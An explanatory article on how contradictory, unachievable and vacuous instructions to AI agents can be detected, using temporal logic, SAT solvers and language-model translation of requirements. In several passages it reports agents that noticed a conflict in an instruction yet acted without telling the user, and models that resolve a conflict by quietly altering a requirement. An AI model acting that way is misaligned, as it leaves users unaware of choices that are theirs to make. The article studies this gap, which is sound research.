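# Can AI agents detect contradictory, unachievable or empty instructions?

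## What makes an instruction contradictory, unachievable or empty

AI agents are programs, most of them now built around a large language model, that carry out instructions by taking actions such as clicking through websites, running code, placing orders and sending messages. Tests of agents mostly measure how often they complete the tasks people set them, on the assumption that the tasks are sound, but some tasks are not. An instruction can ask for two things that exclude each other, require a result that depends on what other people do, or apply only in circumstances that never come up, so that doing nothing fulfils it. More skill does not help with such an instruction, so somebody has to notice the fault and point it out.

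Computer scientists ran into these faults long before language models existed, when they began writing requirements for chips and control software in logic. Their field, formal methods, involves proving properties of programs and specifications. A specification states which behaviours are acceptable, in ordinary language or in logic, so an instruction to an agent counts as one. Formal methods has a separate test for each of the three faults, and each test has an exact meaning, unlike the everyday word "impossible".

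### The three defects

An instruction is contradictory, or unsatisfiable, when no possible behaviour meets all its requirements. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such instructions to test language models. One asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later asks for at least ten.

An instruction is unrealizable when no strategy guarantees its requirements against everything the environment may do, even if some behaviours meet them. The environment is everything the agent does not control, such as customers, other programs and the weather. For example, a mail assistant told to answer every message before its sender writes again can succeed on a quiet day. But if someone sends two messages at the same instant, no assistant can answer the first before the second is sent, so no assistant can guarantee compliance. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications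 of Reactive Systems*, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, distinguishes this fault from logical inconsistency and calls it the subtler danger, because the specification constrains the behaviour of something the implementer does not control.

A specification is free of contradiction if at least one combination of the agent's actions and the events around it satisfies it. It is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever events occur. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) points out that the two conditions are the same if the environment controls nothing.

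A specification is vacuous when it holds for a reason that leaves part of the requirement with no effect. The standard example, also used in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010), is "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never gets a request meets this requirement no matter how it would have responded to one, so the part about acknowledgments has no effect. This defect is the easiest to overlook because a vacuous requirement is marked as met when the system is checked, whereas a contradiction eventually makes something fail.

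### Two rules about backorders

A worked example in Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, which describes a checking feature of an AI coding tool, contains two rules for an ordering system. In simplified wording:

- When an order arrives and there is no stock, place it on backorder (that is, accept it now and deliver when the goods come in).
- Never place an order on backorder.

To test rules like these, a computer needs them in a language with exact rules for time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual choice. It treats behaviour as an endless sequence of steps, a run, since an ordering system, like an operating system, has no natural last moment. At each step every basic statement is either true or false: "order" is true at the steps where an order arrives, "stock" where there are goods to fill it, "backorder" where the system places an order on backorder. The two rules become

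G((order ∧ ¬stock) → backorder)

G(¬backorder)

G means "always", at this step and every later one. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". LTL also has F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". A looser version of the backorder rule, G((order ∧ ¬stock) → F backorder), uses F to let the system place the order on backorder immediately or at any later step.

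The arrow means "implies", and "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. The backorder rule therefore holds at every step where no order arrives or there is stock, whatever the system does. This is how a rule can be satisfied vacuously.

Most people would call the two rules contradictory, but they are not contradictory under the formal test. They fail the test for achievability if the system controls neither the customers nor the stock. The test for emptiness shows that the rules can hold together only vacuously, in runs where the situation that the backorder rule describes never comes up.

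Barnat and colleagues discuss a pair of requirements with the same structure. The first requires an active signal to stay active at the next step, G(a → X a), and the second requires it to be off at the next step, G(a → X ¬a). These also look contradictory but pass the test for contradiction, because both can be met, though only if the signal never comes on. Anyone who takes "consistent" in a checker's output to mean "fine" would accept both pairs.

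### Faults that resemble these

An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one plausible reading. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader produces 1, 2, 3, 4, while another drops the repeated number altogether and produces 1, 3, 4. Either reading makes a sound specification. The backorder rule is also slightly ambiguous, since "no stock" could mean an empty shelf or fewer units than the customer wants.

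Whether an instruction is contradictory, unachievable or empty depends on how it is read, so the same words can be contradictory to one reader and harmless to another. He and colleagues encountered this problem when they built their collection. An instruction that asks for an email of 150–200 words and also asks for it to be brief may or may not contain a conflict, because "brief" has no fixed limit. Their annotators revised such cases until the conflict was beyond dispute. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the scores measure how agents handle clear-cut conflicts, and the conflicts people write by accident are probably often ambiguous.

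An incomplete specification leaves some situation uncovered. The two backorder rules don't cover orders for goods in stock, so a system that discarded those orders would break neither rule. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, give the example of an arbiter, a component that hands out turns on a shared resource. Its rules are that every request eventually gets a turn and that two turns never coincide. A program can obey both by alternating between the two users forever, whether or not anyone has asked for a turn. They add that completeness has no formal definition, because it depends on what the designer had in mind. A program can list the situations in which no rule applies, as Kiro's does, but only the user knows whether they were left out by mistake.

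How difficult a specification is to meet is separate from whether it is realizable. Abadi and colleagues deliberately define realizability broadly, letting their abstract machine compute functions that no real computer can. A specification can therefore be realizable in the formal sense even if no one will ever build a machine that can meet it, so an agent's failure at a task is no evidence that the task is faulty. Conversely, the backorder rules are very simple, but no system can guarantee that it will meet them.

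Some instructions conflict with the facts. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, describes an agent that was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. YouTube dates from 2005, but the agent sorted the videos by upload date and kept scrolling. The request doesn't contradict itself, so recognizing the problem requires knowing roughly how old YouTube is. Such a task is infeasible, meaning that the agent cannot complete it with the tools it has in its current situation. Infeasibility concerns only that situation, whereas unrealizability concerns every situation that might arise.

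*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) divides conflicts similarly. Some are within the instruction, such as being told to click a delete button to save a file, and others are between the instruction and the screen, such as being told to click the red button when every button is blue. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because even the first example depends on knowing what delete buttons do. A formal test can detect either kind of conflict only if someone has added the fact it depends on as another requirement.

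### What a formal guarantee covers

The program that runs these tests, called a solver, gives answers as certain as theorems. If it finds two formulas contradictory, no run can satisfy both. But this result applies to the person's original instructions only if the translation into formulas is faithful, meaning that it preserves what the person meant. Kress-Gazit and Torfah make the same point about programs that a computer derives automatically from a specification, which are correct only relative to that specification.

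Lahiri describes a specification that a language model wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list could be proved to satisfy it, because the specification never required the result to include the common elements. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" in the specification fixed the problem.

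An automated check caught that error by testing the specification on examples with known answers, and found several more that the human reviewers had missed. But someone still has to supply the correct answers for such checks. Both Lahiri and Kiro conclude that the user is the only final judge of whether a specification is right.

### Misses, false alarms and inconclusive verdicts

A checker can miss a defective instruction or raise a false alarm on a sound one. When the checker is a solver, both errors usually come from translating the instructions into formulas. Suppose two contradictory rules refer to the same thing, but the translator writes "backorder" in one and "deferred" in the other. The solver treats the two terms as unrelated, so the formulas pass all three tests and the contradiction is missed.

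False alarms tend to come from common knowledge that the requirements leave out. Kiro's engineers give the example that an order cannot be cancelled before it has been submitted. A solver without that fact will report contradictions in situations that can never occur. The engineers call this unwritten knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements and think it is where their tool can improve most.

Any score for a checker has to count both missed defects and false alarms. He and colleagues mixed their conflicting instructions with 100 conflict-free ones and asked models which was which. They scored the answers by F1, which is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. With equal numbers of sound and defective instructions, a program that always answered "conflict" would score 67%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score of 87.3%, the second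 highest among the models they tried, should be compared with that baseline.

A checker may also return no verdict. Kiro has a language model translate each requirement several times and sets the result aside if the translations differ too much. Solvers can run out of time or memory. Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that no procedure can decide achievability in every case when several components must act together or when the system can observe only part of what is going on. The checker should then report that the result is inconclusive. This should not count as a pass, but an agent treats it as one if it goes ahead because no test found a problem.

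### The order of the checks, and reporting

Someone checking an instruction would translate it into logic, test it for contradiction, then achievability, then emptiness, and report the results. *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (2018) also tests for contradiction before emptiness, checking whether a formula can be satisfied in a meaningful way only if it can be satisfied at all.

The contradiction test comes first because a contradictory specification is also unrealizable and, under the definition in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, vacuous. If the later tests ran first, they would flag the specification without revealing the simpler cause. The contradiction test also requires less computation in the worst case. For LTL, the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, while the time needed for the achievability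 test can grow doubly exponentially.

Detecting a defect in an instruction means recognising it, for instance when asked, while reporting it means telling the user unprompted. A solver reports a defect by giving its verdict, which is its only output, but a language model working on a task may detect a defect without reporting it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is good at spotting conflicts when asked, but when He and colleagues gave it conflicting instructions to carry out, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases.

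In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in five small and mid-sized models. They gave each model two opposed roles of equal standing, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of answers when asked whether the roles were compatible, but in only half when given an ordinary task. Most of those 96% mentioned only a tension, which is weaker than a contradiction, but the gap remains on a stricter count. In 33% of answers when asked, and 7% during a task, the models stated that the two roles could not both be met in full.

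An agent that doesn't report a defect may have missed it, or may have noticed it and said nothing. Huang and colleagues found both cases when they read what their agents had written. Some agents never checked the instruction, while others noted the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

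## Translating instructions into logic

A solver works only on formulas, so someone has to translate an instruction into logic before any of the three tests can run. This used to take an engineer trained in formal methods, which limited the tests to projects that could afford one. Language models can now attempt the translation for anyone, but how useful the tests are depends on how accurate the translation is.

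### From a request to formulas

Amazon's coding tool Kiro uses a language model to turn the user's request into numbered requirements before it designs any software. The requirements follow EARS, a notation in which the keywords WHEN and IF introduce conditions and SHALL introduces the system's response. An optional step called requirements analysis then checks the requirements.

The analysis starts with a language model rewriting requirements that are too vague to test. In logic, "the system shall implement soft deletion" would become a single true-or-false symbol, which leaves a solver nothing to reason about. The rewritten version requires behavior an observer could check, with the deleted record staying available to auditors but disappearing from all ordinary users' views. The model also adds cases the user forgot, such as an attempt to delete a property that still has active leases.

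The rewriting in this example also removes a contradiction. The original requirements were to both remove the record and retain it for audits, and the new version keeps the record but hides it. Kiro describes this stage as automatic, so a conflict in the user's own words may be gone before a solver checks for one. Keeping the record is probably what the user wanted, but a model made that choice.

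Next, the model declares the symbols that the formulas will use: events such as *order_submitted*, states such as *inventory_available* and outputs such as *order_backordered*. Each comes with a short description in English. The model then encodes every requirement as an implication over these symbols. The two backorder rules become

(order_submitted ∧ ¬inventory_available) → order_backordered

¬order_backordered

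The second rule has no condition, so it applies in every situation. These formulas don't need the G and F of the LTL versions because they describe one situation at a time, not an endless run.

The model also adds unstated background facts, for example that a duration cannot be negative or that a timeout means the duration exceeded its maximum. Kiro prompts the model for such facts several times and keeps those that recur often enough.

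### Using disagreement as a signal

A language model that translates the same sentence ten times may produce several different formulas. Some differ only in the order of their conditions, while others differ in meaning. Kiro uses a solver to group formulas that agree in every possible situation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) explain how a solver can decide this in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. To compare formulas φ and ψ, the solver looks for a situation that satisfies ¬(φ = ψ), where one is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. The comparison needs a shared vocabulary, so Amrollahi et al. fix the symbols for each subject area in advance.

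The spread of the translations over the groups gives a number called semantic entropy. The standard formula for entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. If all ten translations are equivalent, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3.

Suppose a model translates the backorder rule ten times. Six translations take "no stock" to mean an empty shelf, and four take it to mean fewer units than the customer wants. The entropy is about 0.97. The solver can also produce a case where the two readings give different results, such as an order for five units when three are on the shelf.

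Kiro compares the entropy with two configurable thresholds. Below the lower one, it accepts the formula from the largest group. Above the upper one, it abstains, on the assumption that the model is guessing and the requirement needs rewording. In between, it turns the difference between the two largest groups into a plain-language question for the user with two possible answers. Option A always keeps the requirement as it is, and option B changes it in a specific way.

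This is a sensible design, but Kiro's description of it gives no accuracy figures for the translation step. The engineers write that models "appear quite good" at formalizing individual requirements, but they also cite a study of requirements engineering at Airbus by Norheim and colleagues (2024), which found only weak evidence that models can do this.

### How often the translations are right

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for tracking the Sun and one for managing thrusters and fuel. Engineers and formal-methods researchers wrote a reference formula in LTL for each. When simply told to translate, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the reference formula for 49 requirements (43.8%). It recovered 98.5% of the basic statements the formulas needed, so its errors were mostly in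 how it combined them.

One typical error concerned timing that the sentence leaves implicit. A requirement stated that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula required this at the very step when the mode is on, whereas the reference used F to allow the system some time. Another error concerned "unless". While two navigation modules are in use, the system must average their angles, unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. Abbreviated, the reference and GPT-4o's version are

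G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

The first formula requires averaging to continue until one of the two exits occurs. The second requires averaging only at steps where all three conditions hold, so averaging is no longer required if the system leaves dual mode in some other way. Even the reference is debatable, because U is usually defined to require that the second condition eventually comes true, while the English sentence seems to allow dual navigation to go on forever.

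Ma and colleagues got much better results by dividing the work between the model and fixed rules. The model breaks a sentence into a tree of conditions and time expressions, and the rules convert the tree into LTL. GPT-4o scored 88.4% with this method and 65.2% without the tree. The test set leaves out requirements with exact deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them.

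More recent models translate requirements with less help. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a basic statement badly (29). In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. The sample is small, and two of the 15 requirements account for a large share of the failures.

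Small models that an organisation can run on its own computers are less accurate without help. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives such models similar translated examples in the prompt, restricts their output to grammatical LTL, and uses a solver to check the formulas for contradictions. On 70 test sentences, the best combination of these supports raised the accuracy of a model with 14 billion parameters from 68.5% to 78.6%, and of one with 7 billion from 7.1% to 40%. On a separate set of 36 hard sentences, the larger model translated 27 correctly, but 18 when Andresel and colleagues removed examples that had the same structure as the test sentences.

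These percentages are for single requirements, but the test for contradiction takes all the requirements together. If a model translates each rule correctly 83% of the time and its errors are independent, it would translate all of a ten-rule instruction correctly only about 16% of the time. To detect a conflict between two particular rules, it needs to translate only those two correctly, which would happen about 69% of the time. These estimates are rough because errors cluster on difficult sentences and so aren't independent.

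Most people also write agents a paragraph rather than a numbered list of rules, so a model first has to find the requirements in it. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on descriptions of three robot scenarios. By the paper's count, the descriptions contained 71 requirements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 28 of them. Of the 55 requirements it produced, 10 matched none of the 71. Some of its additions were plausible but unstated, such as a safe following distance. The solver can't find contradictions that depend on a missed requirement, and an invented requirement can cause a contradiction that the user never wrote.

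When Tagliaferro and colleagues supplied correct requirements and asked only for formal queries, 95.8% of the results compiled, but only 77.8% had the right meaning, as judged partly by another model. About 18% of the results therefore compiled but had the wrong meaning.

### Too weak, too strong

A translation can be too weak, accepting behaviour that the original forbids, or too strong, rejecting behaviour that it allows. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Models had to write a formal description of each problem's valid inputs and correct outputs for Verus, a tool that proves programs correct. The researchers then ran each description on the site's official tests and on inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs.

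Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a condition that was too weak, requiring only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. On another problem, Gemini wrote an elaborate condition that was too strong and rejected correct answers.

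An agent may be able to do a task and still give the solver a faulty specification of it. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification and asked it to write an ordinary program instead. It solved 153 of them.

Whether translation errors make formulas too weak or too strong determines which of the solver's verdicts remain reliable. If every formula is either faithful or too weak, a contradiction between the formulas is also a contradiction between the original requirements, because the originals allow even less. But a verdict of "no contradiction" doesn't show that the originals are consistent. If every formula is either faithful or too strong, any behaviour that satisfies the formulas also satisfies the originals, so a verdict of "no contradiction" is reliable. But a contradiction between the formulas may not exist in the originals. A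 set of translations can contain both kinds of error, and then neither verdict is reliable without a further check.

### A false contradiction and a hidden one

Andresel and colleagues recorded a mistranslation of each kind. Take these two requirements:

- No request shall be granted.
- Some request will be made.

The two sentences are compatible because someone can make a request that is never granted. A correct translation is G(¬granted) ∧ F(request), which many runs satisfy. But the model translated the first sentence as G(¬request), meaning that nobody ever makes a request. This conflicts with F(request), so the solver would report a contradiction that isn't in the user's words.

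The actual experiment included a third requirement, that every request must be granted, so the set really was contradictory. The solver gave the right answer for the wrong reason, but a benchmark that checks only verdicts would count this as a success. To find the mistake, someone has to check which formulas clash.

The other error appeared when the model received a different wording, "requests are never granted", along with the other two requirements. It translated all three correctly and then joined them with "or" (∨) when it should have used "and":

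G(request → F granted) ∨ G(¬granted) ∨ F(request)

Every run satisfies this formula. If a request ever occurs, the third part is true. If none occurs, the first part is true because its condition never arises. The model turned a contradictory instruction into an empty one, so a test for contradiction would not flag it.

LTLGUARD also sends the conflicting formulas back to the model, which tries to resolve the conflict. This is useful if a translation error caused it. But if the user's requirements really do conflict, the model can resolve the conflict only by mistranslating one of them. Andresel and colleagues also show the conflict to the engineer, which is safer.

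### Facts that nobody wrote down

Missing common knowledge can hide real conflicts as well as cause false alarms. Newcomb and Ochoa noticed that models often declare opposites as separate symbols, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". If one rule requires a successful connection and another an unsuccessful one, the solver finds no conflict until someone adds the fact that the two can't both be true.

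Kiro's ordering example could produce a false alarm. One rule requires the system to fulfil any submitted order that is in stock, and another forbids it to fulfil a cancelled and refunded order. The rules conflict if a customer resubmits a cancelled order. That can't happen if the shop gives every new purchase a new order number, and adding this fact to the solver's input removes the conflict.

A language model that supplies the missing facts may add a false one that rules out real situations, which hides any conflicts that arise in them. For example, if the model wrongly added that inventory is always available, the two backorder rules would never appear to conflict. Kiro keeps only the facts that recur across samples, which filters out randomly invented ones but would probably let through a common misconception.

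### Checking whether a translation is faithful

No procedure can settle whether a formula means the same as a sentence, because the sentence has no exact definition to compare the formula with. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, therefore look for a mechanical test that approximates the intuitive idea of having the same meaning.

Kiro relies on agreement between samples, which doesn't reveal errors that a model makes every time. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permitted a manual override except under certain conditions. A typical formula required the override to be available in normal conditions but didn't forbid it in the exceptions, so a system that always permitted the override would satisfy the formula. Four of the six models got this requirement wrong in all five attempts. If a model's five wrong formulas are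 equivalent, their semantic entropy is zero, and Kiro's rule would accept the result.

Comparing repeated attempts can still reveal errors. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex three times on all 581 problems. It succeeded all three times on 202, once or twice on 237, and never on 142. On the 237 with mixed results, comparing the attempts would have exposed a difference between them, but not shown which version was right.

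*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks a language model's formula for a sentence against another formula, derived from a rule-based grammatical analysis of the same sentence. A solver tests whether the two are equivalent. The method is deliberately conservative and keeps only translations that the analysis supports.

A language model can check a translation by comparing the sentence with the formula. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications this way, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, suspect that a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards interpreting the formula as a description of sorting. In their tool, one model translates the formal version back into English without seeing the original, and a second model compares the two English texts. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element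 of a list, but the back-translation described removing the last.

To measure the effect, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal version, some faithful and some not. The formal versions are program contracts in Dafny and theorem statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In about a third of the pairs, the formal version was rewritten without changing its meaning, so that a judge cannot score well just by spotting edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected, so random guessing scores 50%. A single judge that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language, and the two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%.

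Part of this gain came from better prompts. When the single judge got the same list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes, the advantage of the two-step method shrank to between 4.2 and 6.0 points. Hiding the requirement from the first model also helped, since the method caught 6.0 to 8.8 points fewer of the unfaithful pairs when that model could see it. With the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of the method in which the judge also saw the formal text was no more than a point better than the single judge with the list. Better models may therefore make the two-step method unnecessary. The planted errors are also fairly easy, since most of those in Isabelle and Rocq simply negate the whole statement. None of the pairs involve LTL or sets of rules that interact.

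### Restricting the language or asking the user

Restricting what people may write is one way to avoid mistranslation. FRET, a requirements tool that Newcomb and Ochoa describe, accepts only a structured form of English called FRETish and converts it to temporal logic by fixed rules. The conversion is reliable, but writers have to learn the templates and the cases where they fail. That effort is reasonable for engineers who will maintain a specification for years, but too much to ask of someone typing an instruction to an agent. Templates also don't settle whether the writer meant an empty shelf or too few units.

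Tools that map text to predefined patterns do badly when people write freely. Such a tool got one of the 36 hard sentences right. A better compromise is to let people write as they like and have a model translate their text into the restricted form, as both Kiro and Ma and colleagues do. The user or an engineer can then read the translation.

The other remedy is to ask the user. On the same 36 sentences, nl2spec, a tool by Cosler and colleagues (2023), translated 16 correctly with the Codex model alone and 31 once a user could correct the translation of individual phrases. Ma and colleagues report that people using a diagram of each sentence's structure fixed all 13 of their system's remaining errors within ten minutes. These users were engineers and researchers who knew what the formulas should look like. Most users of an agent don't, so questions about concrete situations suit them better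 than questions about logical operators.

Asking the user questions only where samples disagree misses the errors that all the samples share. Kiro partly addresses this by generating examples of behaviour that the formulas allow or forbid, and asking the user about those that a language model flags as surprising. An example in which the override stays available during the exceptions could expose the mistake that most of Newcomb and Ochoa's models kept making. But Kiro also lets users have a language model answer for them, and then the one person who knows the intended meaning no longer checks the examples.

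An agent would probably do best to translate its instructions fully into logic and ask the user a few questions, including one whenever the solver finds a contradiction. The agent can show the user the original sentences behind the conflicting formulas. If the sentences really conflict, the user has to choose between them anyway. If they don't, the user has found a translation error without reading any logic.

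## Whether the requirements can all hold together

Once an instruction has been translated into formulas, a solver can check them for contradictions. If it finds a behaviour that satisfies every formula at once, that shows the requirements are satisfiable. To show that they are contradictory, it has to rule out every possible behaviour.

### How a solver decides

Propositional logic has true-or-false variables, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and no notion of time. Kiro's formulas belong to it. An assignment gives each variable a value, and a formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. Solvers usually start by rewriting a formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause joins variables or negated variables with "or". Since P → Q means the same as ¬P ∨ Q, the two backorder rules become

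¬order ∨ stock ∨ backorder

¬backorder

Three variables allow eight assignments, and three of the eight satisfy both clauses, including the one that makes every variable false. A person can check eight assignments without a solver, but each new variable doubles the number, and 75 variables allow about 4 × 10²² assignments.

Solvers skip most of these rows by deduction. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes the standard method, which alternates between guessing a value for one variable and working out the consequences. If a guess leaves a clause with only one way to be true, the solver must take it, which may force further values. When two forced values clash, the solver traces the clash back to the guesses that caused it, adds a new clause that excludes this combination, and returns to an earlier guess. It stops when every variable has a value and no clause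 fails, or when a clash occurs that no guess caused, which means the formula is unsatisfiable.

LTL formulas describe endless runs, so a single assignment isn't enough. A typical checker builds a finite diagram whose paths represent the runs that could satisfy the formula. It then searches for an endless path on which everything that must "eventually" happen does happen. If any run satisfies the formula, so does one that settles into a repeating loop, which lets the checker print its answer in full. The checker that Andresel and colleagues use returns such a run for a consistent specification and a core for a contradictory one.

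### The backorder rules pass

The simplest run that satisfies both G((order ∧ ¬stock) → backorder) and G(¬backorder) is one step, repeated forever, in which nobody orders anything. A run in which customers order constantly and stock never runs out also satisfies both.

The solver's verdict is correct, but it answers a narrower question than the user had in mind. The user wants to know what happens when an order arrives and there is no stock, and the solver is free to choose a history in which that never happens. To exclude such histories, the checker adds a demand that the situation occurs at least once:

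F(order ∧ ¬stock)

Now no run satisfies all three formulas, because the backorder rule requires the system to place the order on backorder and the other rule forbids it at the step where the order arrives.

This argument is already a proof of unsatisfiability, and a solver can write it in a form that a simple program can check. The usual building block is a rule called resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, then joining what remains of the two gives a clause that must also hold, since x can't be both true and false. For the step where the order arrives, the proof has three lines:

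- ¬order ∨ stock ∨ backorder, together with ¬backorder, gives ¬order ∨ stock.
- ¬order ∨ stock, together with order, gives stock.
- stock, together with ¬stock, gives the empty clause.

The empty clause cannot be true, so the clauses that led to it cannot all hold. Every clause that a solver learns from a clash follows by steps like these. If the solver records the steps, they form a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver or repeating the search.

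The extra demand also shows what the two rules jointly imply. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) explains that a specification guarantees a property exactly when adding the property's negation makes the specification unsatisfiable. The backorder rules therefore guarantee that no customer will ever order something that is out of stock. They don't contradict each other, but the shop can satisfy both only if that prediction about its customers is true.

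A checker should therefore run the test once on the requirements as written, then once more for each conditional rule, assuming that the rule's condition occurs at some point. For a rule of the form G(P → Q), this means adding F P to the whole set. Ten such rules need ten extra runs, which take little computation.

Even this misses some conflicts, such as the one between Kiro's rules for orders in stock and for cancelled orders, which clash only when the same order meets both conditions. To find such conflicts, the checker has to assume conditions in pairs, and ten rules give 45 pairs. Finding a clash among three conditions would require testing triples.

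An instruction can fail the check under these added assumptions without containing a mistake. A building controller might have one rule to keep a room below 30 degrees and another to sound an alarm if it exceeds 40. The room can't reach 40 degrees while the first rule holds, but the alarm is a precaution in case that rule is broken. Only the user can tell a precaution from an oversight, so the checker should present the result as a question.

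### Finding the requirements that clash

A user told only that a list of forty requirements is contradictory still has a long search for the conflict. An unsatisfiable core shortens that search by identifying a subset of the requirements that is contradictory on its own. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022), which deals with runs that end, distinguishes minimal cores from minimum ones. Removing any one requirement from a minimal core makes the rest satisfiable, while a minimum core has the fewest requirements of any core. Minimal cores are much easier to find and are usually good enough for debugging.

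The simplest way to find one is to delete requirements one at a time. Suppose the shop's specification has four rules:

1. Place out-of-stock orders on backorder.
2. Never place an order on backorder.
3. Send a confirmation email for every order.
4. Ship every order that is in stock.

The checker also assumes that an out-of-stock order arrives at some point. It removes rule 1 and finds that the remaining rules can be satisfied together, so rule 1 is necessary to the conflict and the checker puts it back. The same happens with rule 2. Without rule 3 the set is still contradictory, so the checker discards that rule permanently, and then does the same with rule 4. After four tests, rules 1 and 2 are left.

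The assumption about the order stayed in place throughout because the user didn't write it and can't usefully delete it. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) explicitly distinguishes "soft" constraints, which may appear in the core, from "hard" ones, which always apply. Background facts would normally be hard constraints too.

Many solvers can produce a core as a by-product of their proof. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses solvers to check whether a language model's answers are consistent, uses deletion only when the solver doesn't provide a core. It also tests for consistency after each new answer, to identify which one introduced a contradiction. An agent could likewise run this test each time a user adds an instruction during a long conversation.

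A set of requirements may have several cores. For example, one email in the ConInstruct collection must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. If we add a maximum of seven, the demand for at least ten conflicts with each of the other two requirements. A checker that deletes "exactly five" first will report the conflict between ten and seven. If the user then drops the maximum of seven, the email is still impossible, so the checker has to run again after each repair until the whole set passes.

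### What the test costs

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that propositional satisfiability is NP-complete. This means that a proposed assignment is quick to check, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into this one. No known method is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The difficulty depends heavily on the form of the clauses. If no clause has more than two members (2-SAT), the problem can be solved in linear time. A clause such as ¬a ∨ b is equivalent to the implication a → b, and a contradiction in 2-SAT is always a loop of implications that leads from some variable to its negation and back. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, build test formulas for language models around such loops to vary the length of the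 contradiction separately from the length of the text.

With three members per clause (3-SAT), the problem is NP-complete again. Researchers often study it with random formulas, whose behaviour depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly every formula is satisfiable and solvers quickly find an assignment. When there are many, nearly every formula is contradictory and solvers quickly find a clash. The share of satisfiable formulas drops sharply at around 4.26 clauses per variable, where solvers need the most work. Until this year, it was a well-known open problem whether a sharp threshold exists for every clause length above two. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, credits Carenini with the first proof and an internal model at OpenAI with a second shortly afterwards.

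Some contradictions that are obvious to a person take a solver a lot of work. Eight meetings can't be held at the same hour in seven rooms if each room holds only one meeting. A person sees this by counting, but resolution, the proof method many solvers rely on, has no counting step, and its proofs of this kind of contradiction grow exponentially with the number of meetings. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) found that a solver called Glucose ran into 7 conflicts when proving that four items don't fit into three places, and 7,100 with eight items and seven places.

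Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that the test for LTL is PSPACE-complete. It can take a very long time, partly because some short formulas can be satisfied only by very long runs. A few lines of LTL can describe a 40-digit binary counter, which takes about a trillion steps to return to its starting value, so the satisfying run is too long to write down and check.

First-order logic can also express statements about all objects of some kind, such as "every customer has an account manager". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that checking consistency in this logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every formula. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of contradiction if the requirements are contradictory, but it may never end if they are consistent.

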